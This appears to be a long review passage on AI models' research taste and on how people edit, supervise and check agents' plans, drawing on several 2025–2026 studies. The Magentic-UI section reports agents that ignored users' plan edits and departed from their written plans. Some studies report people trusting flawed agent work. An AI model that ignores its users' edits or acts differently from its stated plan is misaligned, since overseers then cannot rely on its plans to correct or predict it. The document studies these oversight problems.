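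Opus 5.5's lead in efficiency is much larger than its lead in final results. It improved on a simple starting solution by only 14% more than the best expert did. Most experiments late in an attempt add little to the score, so a slightly better Researcher can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. The efficiency lead matters most to a laboratory short of GPU time. A laboratory that only cares about the final result gains less, but it would also save money, because an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

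### How fast the models improved

The compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). Final scores did not accelerate in the same way, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period. The faster trend may partly reflect the shape of the experts' curves, because small gains in score save more GPU time as models approach the experts' level.

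Even so, models have changed a lot since the study of research ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4o, from about the same time, scored 0.06. A model of that generation needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the best expert passed within the first few hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which led the automated search on the speed task, was only about twice as efficient as GPT-4o.

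### What is left of the tacit-knowledge argument

Opus 5.5 did not trail the experts in choosing experiments, which suggests that their unwritten know-how is not essential for this or that models can acquire enough of it, perhaps from published text or from training on other tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the skill may have grown as a by-product of general progress, since laboratories may not yet be training models for it directly.

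They also tested one skill separately: predicting how an experiment will turn out. Models read the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from the main runs, along with the earlier results from each run, and predicted the scores. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from simply guessing that the score would stay the same and the smallest error that random variation allows. No experts made the same predictions, so it is unclear whether models or experts predict better.

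The lack of a correct procedure mattered less than Feng and colleagues' argument implies, because a model can do without a verifier for its plan if it has a fast and reliable one for the result. Nobody could write down the right series of experiments for selecting text in nine languages, but each experiment that produces a solution also produces a score, usually within ten minutes of the end of training, and the Researcher can learn from that score.

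The argument is therefore stronger for research that has no such score. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and received no scores while working. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts could see their scores. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly tested its work on a set-aside part of its training data, and the results were often a poor guide to the real score.

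Experts also remained better at judging whether a result was more than noise. The best of them began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Tacit knowledge can't fully explain this difference, because statistics textbooks recommend repeating measurements. The model presumably had this advice in its training data but did not act on it.

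### Choosing the question

*TastyBench*, a December 2025 attempt to measure research taste, separates strategic taste, which includes choosing a good problem, from tactical taste. TasteVal covers only part of the tactical side. In the nine-language task, someone had already decided that predicting web text was a useful goal and that Zulu should count as much as Chinese. The Researcher did not have to decide whether the project was worth 40 hours of GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn say they do not measure the choice of problem.

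The tasks also required little invention. A language model classified 540 of the models' submitted solutions and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either. Models and experts mostly combined known methods, so the test provides little evidence about research that needs a new method.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, came closer to testing how well models choose a research direction. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, and most other models did little better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%.

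Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they had talked in pairs and the team had kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about. It reached that 77% when the team also dropped pairs of proposals with similar scores. When two proposals are close in quality, there may be no settled expert opinion for a model to match. And since nobody carried out the proposals, a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

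In a LessWrong forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators doubted that gains on one hard-to-verify benchmark would easily carry over to others, because if they did, models would be much stronger by now.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' research proposals with what researchers went on to do. The agents searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Zhong and colleagues then checked how many of the ideas in papers from 2026 also appeared in the proposals. This overlap was only 18% of the overlap between papers by different human teams. The six models tested did not include the strongest of late 2026.

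The proposals were closer to the human papers on what to study than on how to study it. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received a topic in automated research, its proposals shared a problem with 3.4% of the human papers and an approach with 0.4%. The human papers matched one another on problem at a rate of 19.1% and on approach at a rate of 4.5%. For example, a human team and one of DeepSeek's proposals both addressed how to adapt a trained model to a changing environment without losing what it already knew. The team kept the original model fixed and updated a small set of added weights, while the proposal changed no weights and looked up stored observations.

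Zhong and colleagues conclude that models' main weakness is turning a problem into a concrete approach. TasteVal seems to conflict with this, since its best models were good at deciding how to tackle a given problem. That may be partly because they are stronger models. But TasteVal's models could also run an experiment, see that it had failed and try another, whereas the agents in IdeaTaste had to commit to an approach on paper.

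Matching what other people publish is also a doubtful measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings when eleven reviewers compared the models' proposals with real papers. The reviewers were not told which were which, but they correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation but 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst on expected success, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign that they were weak ideas and not missed opportunities. But failed projects are less likely to become papers, which gave the human papers an advantage. The reviewers were also, again, judging ideas from written descriptions, and such judgements predicted results poorly in the study by Si and colleagues.

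Some forecasts of AI progress depend on how models' research choices compare with experts'. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which estimates how quickly AI could speed up its own development, the median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this calculation a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments.

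None of these tests had people and models choose together. An expert reviewing Opus 5.5's experiments might have done better than either alone, perhaps just by asking for a second run before accepting a small gain.

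## Everyday errands: what happened when users edited the plan

People who can change an agent's plan can repair its mistakes, but they can also add their own. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found both effects in a study of 248 people who ran six everyday errands with an agent. Some participants could edit the plan, some could supervise its execution, some could do both and some could do neither. The errands ended correctly 54% of the time when participants could do neither and 56% of the time when they could do both.

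The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. Later studies used better models, and people still often approved faulty work.

### Four groups and six errands

The agent followed the plan-then-execute design, turning each main step of its numbered plan into a single action in a simulated bank, phone or travel service. He et al. drew on the LLM-Modulo idea of pairing a model with a verifier, but had people do the checking.

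The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and each group had 60 to 64 people. Those allowed to edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the work began. Those allowed to supervise saw each action before the agent took it, and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. Everyone did all six errands, in random order, and earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result.

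Three of the starting plans had a flaw and three were correct. The table shows how often each errand ended with the right result.

| Errand | Flaw in the starting plan | Neither | Supervising only | Editing only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make two currency trades | Both trades in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
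| Book a TV repair | A last step that matches no available action | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set weekday alarms | None | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights to Amsterdam and back | None | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a week in Japan | None | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

### Two trades in one step

In the currency errand, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan had two main steps. Step 1 was to log in, and Step 2 was to "conduct foreign exchange transactions", with one set of sub-steps for buying the euros and another for selling the dollars.

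The agent took only one action per main step, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped. To fix the plan, a participant had to split step 2 into two main steps, and the editor had a button for this.

No run succeeded with the original plan, so editing it was the only way to complete this errand. Supervisors had a chance to notice that the second trade was missing, but by then they could no longer add a step. In the two groups that could edit the plan, 10% and 13% of people completed both trades, or about 14 people out of 121.

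That is a poor result, but the flaw was unusual. Anyone reading the plan as ordinary English would see both trades, in the right order and with the right amounts. The plan fails only because of how the software treats main steps. A tutorial had explained this rule, but participants had to remember it and apply it to a plan that otherwise made sense. An agent that can take several actions within one step would have completed the same plan.

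### Edits that spoiled correct plans

In the alarm errand, the user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The agent's plan, which needed no changes, was to set the weekday alarm, cancel it for Thursday and set a new one for Thursday evening. When users could edit the plan but not supervise, the errand succeeded only 75% of the time, compared with 95% when they had no involvement.

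He et al. graded every plan from 1 to 5. The alarm plan started at 5.0 and fell to an average of 4.3 in the editing-only group and 4.8 in the group that could do both. The flight and trip plans also started at 5.0 and ended between 4.6 and 4.8. Without the plans that users had made worse, the editing-only group's success with the alarms went back up to 94%, so the bad edits account for nearly all of the loss.

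Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Deleting a step also removed everything under it, and some participants asked for an undo button, which the editor lacked. A user could, for example, delete the step that cancels Thursday's alarm, thinking the new alarm would replace the old one, and the phone would then ring at both times. Similarly, the coding agents in an earlier section could fail to do a step at all if their plan left it out.

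The TV repair plan ended with a step for sending the user the reservation number. The software had no action for that, so in the researchers' example the agent requested the repair a second time. Deleting the last step would have solved the problem, yet the plan's average grade fell from 3.0 to 2.7 in one editing group and to 2.9 in the other.

Editing may have done slightly more harm than these figures show. He and colleagues excluded four people as outliers because more than three of their six plans were of low quality. Only the currency plan started with a grade that low, so each of them must have spoiled at least three other plans.

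### A correct plan and the wrong itinerary

The trip errand was to arrange a week in Japan with seven stops, including the deer park in Nara on 4 October, and hotels at no more than 10,000 yen a night. The agent planned to draw up several itineraries, ask the user to choose one, and then book the hotels. He et al. graded this plan as perfect.

Without supervision, the agent did not check with the user. It usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, then booked hotels to match. Supervisors could compare the itinerary with the request and select a different one. Supervision raised the success rate from about 5% (6% and 3% in the two unsupervised groups) to about 22% (23% and 22% in the two supervised groups), its largest effect on any errand. More than three-quarters of supervisors still ended up with a wrong result.

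Editing could not have prevented this error, because the plan already included a step to ask. Oota and colleagues' household and web agents also departed from their own plans, so it is risky to rely on a plan to predict what an agent will do. Yet according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced software developers save effort by treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions.

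### No consistent benefit

He and colleagues had predicted that editing and supervising would each raise success, that editing would make people better at judging the plan, and that supervising would make them better at judging the result. The experiment supported none of these four predictions. Editing had a statistically clear effect on success in two errands, raising it for the currency trades and lowering it for the alarms. Supervising had a statistically clear effect on success only in the trip errand.

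The group that could do both had a success rate two percentage points higher than the group that could do neither. All of that difference came from the currency errand; on the other five, both groups averaged 64%. On a stricter score, which required the agent's actions to match the expected sequence exactly, the group with no involvement did best, at 53% compared with 46% to 48% for the others. That score also penalises harmless extra actions, such as an additional flight search, so it probably makes human involvement look worse than it was.

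The paper's summary is more favourable to supervision than its tables are. It warns that editing can damage a good plan, but concludes that involvement in execution has "a more stable positive impact on task performance". Among people who could not edit, supervising lowered success on four errands, made no difference on one and raised it only on the trip. For those who could edit, supervising raised success on five of the six errands, and the average rose from 47% to 56%. Supervisors in that group may have been correcting damage from their own edits, or may have understood the plan better after working on it. With about 60 people in each group, differences of a few percentage points on one errand could also be chance.

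The best average in the paper, 58%, is for people who both edited and supervised, in an analysis that excludes plans the users had made worse. Excluding those plans is a reasonable way to study supervision separately, but it leaves out one of the main drawbacks of letting people edit, so the 56% better reflects what full involvement achieved.

Editing and supervising also took effort. People who could edit reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who supervised reported working harder. He and colleagues had planned for the study to take half an hour, but they paid the group that could both edit and supervise for an extra ten minutes. The group that could edit but not supervise had the lowest average success of the four groups.

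### Trusting the good and the bad alike

Before each plan ran, participants said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome. The two groups that could not edit all saw the same six plans, so their answers are easy to compare. They trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones, 87% of the time.

He and colleagues call trust "calibrated" when someone trusts a correct plan or distrusts a flawed one. All four groups scored about 50% on this measure, the same as someone who trusted all six plans. One participant wrote that they left most of the plans alone because "they looked fine". The plans were well organised and covered most of what the user asked for, and He and colleagues think this made them convincing even when they were wrong.

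The measure overstates misplaced trust in the credit card plan. That plan counts as flawed because it had no step for looking up the full card number, but 78% of the runs with no involvement still ended correctly, so a participant who trusted it to produce the right outcome would usually have been right. Trusting the trip plan counts as good judgement, even though it led to the wrong itinerary 94% of the time when nobody intervened. The currency errand is the clearest example of misplaced trust, since about 85% of these participants trusted a plan that never worked.

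People judged better when they could see the result than when they had only the plan. In the group with no involvement, only 11% distrusted the currency plan when they read it, but 48% distrusted the outcome after the agent had carried it out. Even then, not everyone noticed the missing trade.

People who knew more about language models or automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but they were no more successful. Those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging the results. People who had no control were the most confident in both the plans and their execution. Being able to intervene lowered people's confidence, which may have been reasonable given that nearly half of the errands failed.

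### Checking work by newer agents

Checking an agent's work is still hard, even with better models. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people in each, using the Magentic-UI research prototype. In the first, the participants all worked at a large technology company and knew about agents. They could edit the plan, watch the browser and read a description of every action. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

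Some of the errors were small and easy to miss in a long record. When one participant ordered food, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant believed the log. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, an interface built around such a list helped people find errors faster, but it barely changed how often they reached the right verdict. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the original interface that the agent was correct. With 12 participants, a modest gain in accuracy would be hard to detect,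 but the rise in misplaced confidence was a large effect.

Programmers make similar mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective without causing an error message. Participants were often highly confident when they had missed a silent defect. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed it, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

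Making people stop and think about a plan can help. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an agent's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. Before judging the work, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

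Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Using both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse. But participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that let its users choose would probably end up with the less effective kind. Questions about assumptions may work well because a plan can be logical and still start from something false. In the aquarium task, for example, a reader could follow every step of the calculation without asking whether the agent had the right ticket price for a two-year-old.

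All these participants knew they were in a study and worked for a short time, so the results don't show how attentive users would stay over months of daily use.

### Errands with an answer key

He and colleagues took the errands from an existing set of test tasks and fixed the correct result of each in advance. This let them score every run but meant participants could only catch errors. The participants had no preferences to add, because the alarm, the money and the holiday were not theirs.

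The flight errand shows how artificial this can be. The user has an important meeting "next Wednesday" and asks for a flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning, returning tomorrow night. Unless tomorrow is that Wednesday, the traveller will miss the meeting. A good human assistant would ask about the date. In the experiment, the plan to fly tomorrow counted as perfect, and a participant who changed the date would have lowered its score.

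The currency errand is odd too, since both trades turn dollars into euros and a real customer might well combine them. In the trip errand, choosing an itinerary would normally be a matter of taste, but only one choice counted as correct. Some edits that lowered a plan's grade may therefore have been sensible changes to a strange request. This is less likely for the alarms, because that request was fairly unambiguous.

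The results therefore show how well people catch errors in a plan that has a known right answer, not whether they would improve a plan for their own holiday. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, participants ran one task of their own choosing and often changed their idea of a correct result as the agent worked. Scoring against an answer key written in advance can't account for such changes of mind. Because of these changes, the researchers expect people to keep reviewing agents' work even as models improve.

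### Whether a stronger model needs the help

Many of the mistakes in the errands experiment probably reflect the age of the model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Of 717 runs that had a top-graded plan, 235 still failed. In almost half of these failures, the model could not produce a valid action at some step, for instance because it named no action. In almost all the others, it chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as the itinerary number.

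A newer agent would make fewer errors of both kinds, so more errands would be like the one with the alarms, where, by the researchers' scoring, editing the plan could only do harm.

*Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives some evidence of what happens as models improve. In the study, 226 engineering students wrote instructions for a robot that had to cross a small grid without hitting obstacles, and a language model turned each instruction into a route. The students could either state just the goal ("visit A, B and C without hitting anything") or plan the route themselves by listing squares for the robot to pass through.

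In the easiest task, the robot had to visit three checkpoints in any order. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a model without built-in reasoning, produced a fully correct route 22.0% of the time, and 61.0% of its routes hit an obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, produced a fully correct route 51.5% of the time, and 31.7% of its routes hit an obstacle. Only the reasoning model attempted the harder tasks, in which the robot had to visit three or four checkpoints in order without entering any square twice.

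| Model and task | All instructions | Student listed squares | Student stated only the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without reasoning, 3 checkpoints in any order | 22% | 38% | 14% |
| With reasoning, 3 checkpoints in any order | 52% | 47% | 52% |
| With reasoning, 3 checkpoints in strict order | 34% | 39% | 34% |
| With reasoning, 4 checkpoints in strict order | 22% | 35% | 15% |

Human planning nearly tripled the weaker model's success. It made no clear difference to the stronger model on the easy task, but more than doubled its success on the hardest one. Dicke concludes that people should take back more of the planning when a task goes beyond what the model can do. This fits the errands experiment, where user involvement helped most with the two errands the agent almost always failed alone.

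The thesis is weaker evidence for this than the table suggests. The students wrote separate instructions for the two models, so the models' results differ partly because of what people wrote. The students also chose their own style of instruction, and those who listed squares may have been better at the puzzle. Before the harder tasks, instructors encouraged everyone to give the model spatial hints. Only 15 instructions for the hardest task listed squares, although Dicke ran each one three times.

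The labels are also rough. A language model sorted the instructions, mainly by counting coordinates, and Dicke compared its labels with manual ones for only ten of them. One of those ten gave the obstacles' positions and asked the model to find the route, but it counted as a route planned by the student.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, is also well behind current models. A newer model might solve all three tasks from the goal alone. If so, Dicke's results would lead us to expect human planning to help only on harder tasks.

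### The pattern across hundreds of experiments

He et al. compared people working with an agent to the agent working alone. They did not measure how well people would do the errands by themselves, though most people can set an alarm without an agent. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the systems were older types of AI that classify or predict, not agents.

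To combine experiments with different scores, the researchers used an effect size, g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation.

A g of 0.5 means that the combination scored half a standard deviation higher. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). So AI usually helped people, but on average, using only the stronger of the two would have been better still.

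That comparison is demanding, because someone deciding how to do a job may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is better at it. The average also combines two large, opposite effects. Combining people with AI improved on both when the people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One of the experiments shows how this can happen. It used the same set-up for two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that how well people can tell when to overrule the AI depends on how good they are at the task themselves.

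The errands follow a similar pattern, but part of it is arithmetic. If an agent already sets alarms correctly 95% of the time, users' edits can improve few of the results and spoil many. If it fails at every currency trade, edits can't make the results worse. The split in the meta-analysis is harder to explain this way, because the AI was equally accurate on the birds and the reviews.

Combinations did worse than the better of the two in decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), but slightly better in creation tasks, such as writing or making images (g = 0.19). Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Checking a plan against an answer key is closer to a decision task, while planning one's own holiday is more like a creation task.

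The overall loss may not hold for every period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis had no clear overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But a much larger update still shows a loss. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature on generative AI and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35).

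The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the automated work, and they included only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to use older models. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 collection, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a user approves an agent's plan. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. The 2026 update has more experiments of that kind, and combinations of people and AI did better in those. Dividing the work may not be the cause, since researchers may choose to divide tasks in which people and AI clearly have different strengths. In He and colleagues' experiment, the agent and its supervisor both worked on the same steps,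 and the supervisor had to notice the agent's mistakes.

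## Tools for planning together: literature research and web tasks

Participants in the errands experiment had no preferences of their own to add to a plan. Other researchers have built tools for people with a stake in the work. The person and an agent write a plan together and revise it as results come in. Users of one such tool, Cocoa, felt better able to steer the agent, and users of another, AMBIPOM, found editing less tiring. Neither study found that people got better results.

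### Wants that form during the work

The main argument for steering in subjective work is that people often learn what they want only when they see options or partial results. If so, they can't describe what they want in their first request, however carefully they write.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a language model for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal, and it feels wrong for reasons the user can't name. They don't know how to answer the model's question about what tone they would like. They then find a very emotional draft too much and a toned-down version too distant. The user realises only after several drafts that they want something personal but restrained.

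Kim and colleagues draw on studies of designers and writers, whose understanding of a problem changes as they try out solutions, and turn the idea into a simple model. Let Iₜ be the set of requirements that the user can state at turn t of the conversation. The user would also recognise certain refinements of these requirements, but can't yet state them. After each response from the assistant,

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {refinements that the response showed or specifically asked about}.

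For example, a user who wants a poem about an animal sees a draft about a dog and realises that the animal should be a pet. Asking "What kind of pet?" doesn't help, because the user has not thought of a cat, but a draft with a cat in it might make them realise they want one in the poem. An agent that is good at asking travellers about their existing preferences would still miss preferences they have not yet formed.

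*DuetUI* (2025), which describes a tool for designing interfaces with an agent, reports that all 12 people in a preliminary study began with a basic aim and refined it after seeing a first result. *Conversations in Space* (2026) reviews earlier work on writing and decision-making tools that suggests a similar pattern.

We can't tell from these observations whether a preference was new or the person had just forgotten to mention it. The traveller who sees that the evening flight from Berlin costs £90 more may be weighing a night at home against money for the first time, or she may have wanted to be home all along. Showing her the flights works in both cases. The difference matters more when we ask whether an agent could have known her preference in advance.

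The argument supports showing people results early. It gives less support to having them approve a complete plan before work begins, because they would still be judging it before seeing any results. For example, they would approve a step such as "book a central hotel" before seeing any hotels.

### Cocoa: a plan that people can change as it runs

Feng and colleagues designed Cocoa so that researchers can go back and forth between planning and doing. A researcher highlights a question in her project notes, such as how AI agents could ask people for feedback in new ways. The agent reads the notes and offers several plans, and the one she picks appears in her document as a bulleted list. The plan might be to list relevant topics, choose a few key papers, search for similar ones and summarise the common themes.

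The user can assign each step to the agent or to herself with a switch. If she assigns herself the choice of key papers, the agent lists the topics and then waits for her to choose. She can delete papers from a search result or add ones that the agent missed, and the later steps use the corrected list. She can run the steps one at a time or all together. If she rewrites a step and the following ones no longer make sense, the agent replaces them.

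Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in computing tried Cocoa between October and December 2024. Each spent 25 minutes using Cocoa to work on an open question from their own project, and 25 minutes using an ordinary chat window to work on another. Both interfaces used the same agent, which ran on GPT-4o.

| Median rating, 1–5 | Chat | Cocoa | Significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
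| Easy to steer towards something helpful | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Easy to use | 4.5 | 4 | No |
| Useful and insightful | 3.5 | 3.5 | No |

No participant rated Cocoa as harder to steer than the chat. With the chat, participants spent about 13.5 minutes of the session looking at the agent's output and less than one minute asking it to change something it had produced. With Cocoa, they spent about 8.5 minutes looking at output and nearly four minutes changing results or doing steps themselves. Feng and colleagues see this as a move from passive reading to active work. This change is an improvement if the extra reading in the chat was idle, but less clearly so if participants were using it to check the agent's claims.

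The plans had 86 steps. Participants edited 28 of them, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted four, so they left most of the agent's proposals alone. Feng and colleagues do not say how many edits corrected a mistake and how many expressed a preference, but some of their examples show participants forming preferences. One participant wanted papers on practical interventions and got unexpected search terms. She kept most of them because they broadened her idea of what a solution could be. Another reran a search to cover the journals and conferences she preferred, then changed the rest of the plan based on the results.

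Cocoa's higher rating for steering is believable, since it offers more ways to steer, but it is weaker evidence that people did better research. The only measure of quality was the participants' own opinion, and the two tools tied on usefulness. The questionnaire asked whether participants were satisfied with their notes, but the paper reports no comparison for that question. One of Cocoa's designers ran every session, which may have led participants to rate the new tool more favorably. Because the chat had no editable plan, the study can't separate the value of changing a plan midway from the value of having a plan to edit.

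### The steps that researchers kept

During the lab sessions, most participants gave every step to the agent, including the high-level steps that Cocoa had assigned to the participants by default. Some were curious about what the agent would do. One said there was too little time to do her own steps properly.

Seven of the sixteen then used Cocoa for a week on real projects, and they kept more of the work. The steps they kept often involved:

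- making strategic decisions about the project
- developing and writing arguments
- running experiments and evaluations
- reading important papers closely
- working out the main idea and what was new about it.

One participant looked up the key literature with the agent, added insights from interviews she had conducted, and then had the agent propose interventions based on both. She said she would have given the agent more steps if she had only been starting to explore the topic. Another participant often did the last step himself because it concerned the project's main innovation, and he did not trust the agent with something nobody had done before.

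Feng and colleagues identify two reasons for people to keep a step for themselves: they can do it better than the agent, or doing it is valuable in itself. The first reason depends on what the agent can do. Cocoa's agent could not run code or look at figures, so its users had to run their own experiments. As described earlier, newer models choose experiments well when they can see a score, and a researcher with such an agent might hand over some of the steps these seven kept. The second reason would still apply. In interviews before Cocoa was designed, one doctoral student said of reading and tinkering that "the process is as helpful as the final result," because it was where the ideas came from. Another worried that the work would no longer feel like their own.

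The seven volunteers had all used Cocoa before and may have liked it more than the nine who did not continue. The week shows how people who choose to use Cocoa divide the work with it, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether their projects benefited.

### Magentic-UI: how much a simulated helper adds

In Magentic-UI, which handles web tasks, files and code, Mozannar and colleagues treat the user as one more member of a team of agents. A lead agent writes a plan in which each step names the team member who will do it, and the user can edit the steps, ask for a new plan or accept it. Once work begins, the user can pause the team and take over the browser. The lead agent can ask the user for help, though its instructions are to try everything else first. It needs the user's approval again to change the plan.

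Mozannar and colleagues measured the value of this help by replacing the user with a second language model. The agents attempted 162 questions from GAIA, a test whose questions have short, fixed answers but may require web searches, files and code. A typical question asks what check digit an ID number from a plant database would have if it were an ISBN. The simulated user commented on the plan, answered requests for help, and gave a final answer if the agents did not.

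| Set-up | Questions right | Share | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o agents alone | 49 | 30.3% | – |
| Helped by o4-mini, a stronger model | 69 | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Helped by GPT-4o with extra information | 84 | 51.9% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human feedback could greatly improve results, with a fraction of the effort of doing the tasks by hand. There are three reasons to expect smaller gains with real users.

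The extra information included a plan for each question, written by a person who had solved it, whereas few people who ask an agent a question already know how to find the answer. These plans also often contained the answer. Mozannar and colleagues told the helper to give only indirect guidance, but it still revealed the answer in about 6% (roughly eight) of the questions that the agents answered for themselves.

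The helper also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 questions. Adding the eight leaks gives 37 questions, slightly more than the 35-question rise in the score. The supplied and leaked answers must account for less of the rise than this, because some of the helper's answers were probably wrong and the agents would have got some of the leaked questions right anyway. But the published figures don't rule out that most of the gain came from a helper who knew the answer. This is the Clever Hans problem that Kambhampati's group warned about. A cleaner test would remove the answers from the human-written plans and count every question the agents could not finish as a failure.

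The o4-mini helper had no such notes, so leaks can't explain its gain of 20 questions. Requests for help can't explain most of it either, since the agents asked for help in only about seven tasks. The rest must have come from comments on plans, final answers or chance. However, a user could get a similar benefit by running the agents on the stronger model. With o4-mini and no helper, Magentic-UI scored 42.5% on a separate set of GAIA questions, almost the same as the GPT-4o agents with o4-mini's help.

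The third reason is that the agents were weak to begin with. By July 2025, the best system on GAIA's public leaderboard scored about 80% on that separate set without help. A helper could raise such a system's score by at most about 20 points, and would spend much of its time reviewing work that was already correct.

Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time, not only when the agent asks. But users can also spoil a correct plan, as people did with the weekday alarms. The simulation is better evidence that missing information limits agents than that the average user can provide that information.

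### Why twelve users edited their plans

The answers to GAIA's questions don't depend on personal preference, so the simulation also can't test whether people improve a plan by adding their preferences. To study this, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. The participants ordered a pizza, collected tuna recipes and calculated the savings from annual aquarium passes, all at the same time.

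Participants often changed the plan before accepting it, seven of them mainly to add subjective preferences. They also kept changing plans after work had begun, because neither they nor the agent had thought of every criterion at the start. One participant said that when she asked for restaurant recommendations, she would have liked the agent to ask about her budget and whether she was vegan. The agent also lacked facts that only the user could provide. It assumed that another participant was not a resident of Washington state, though residency affects the price of a Seattle Aquarium ticket.

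The agent did not always act on the changes. Three participants found that it had not included their edits in the plan, and one complained that it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do." As with Oota and colleagues' agents, the written plan did not reliably show what the agent would do.

Participants mostly favored the approval steps for payments and emails, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Several wanted a third option, besides yes and no, to change the action. Some found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after requesting the change themselves.

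Nine of the 12 participants found the system easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it often. Participants who felt safe were not always careful. One noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site and decided to trust it anyway. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that most attempts at this question ended with a wrong answer. A better model might use the official site without help, but someone would still have to tell it whether the family lived in Washington.

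### AMBIPOM: more ways to edit a plan

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes to a plan in three respects. A person can change the plan directly or describe the change in words. The change can apply to the whole plan or to selected steps. It can be a single edit, such as deleting a step, or a larger operation, such as merging several steps into one.

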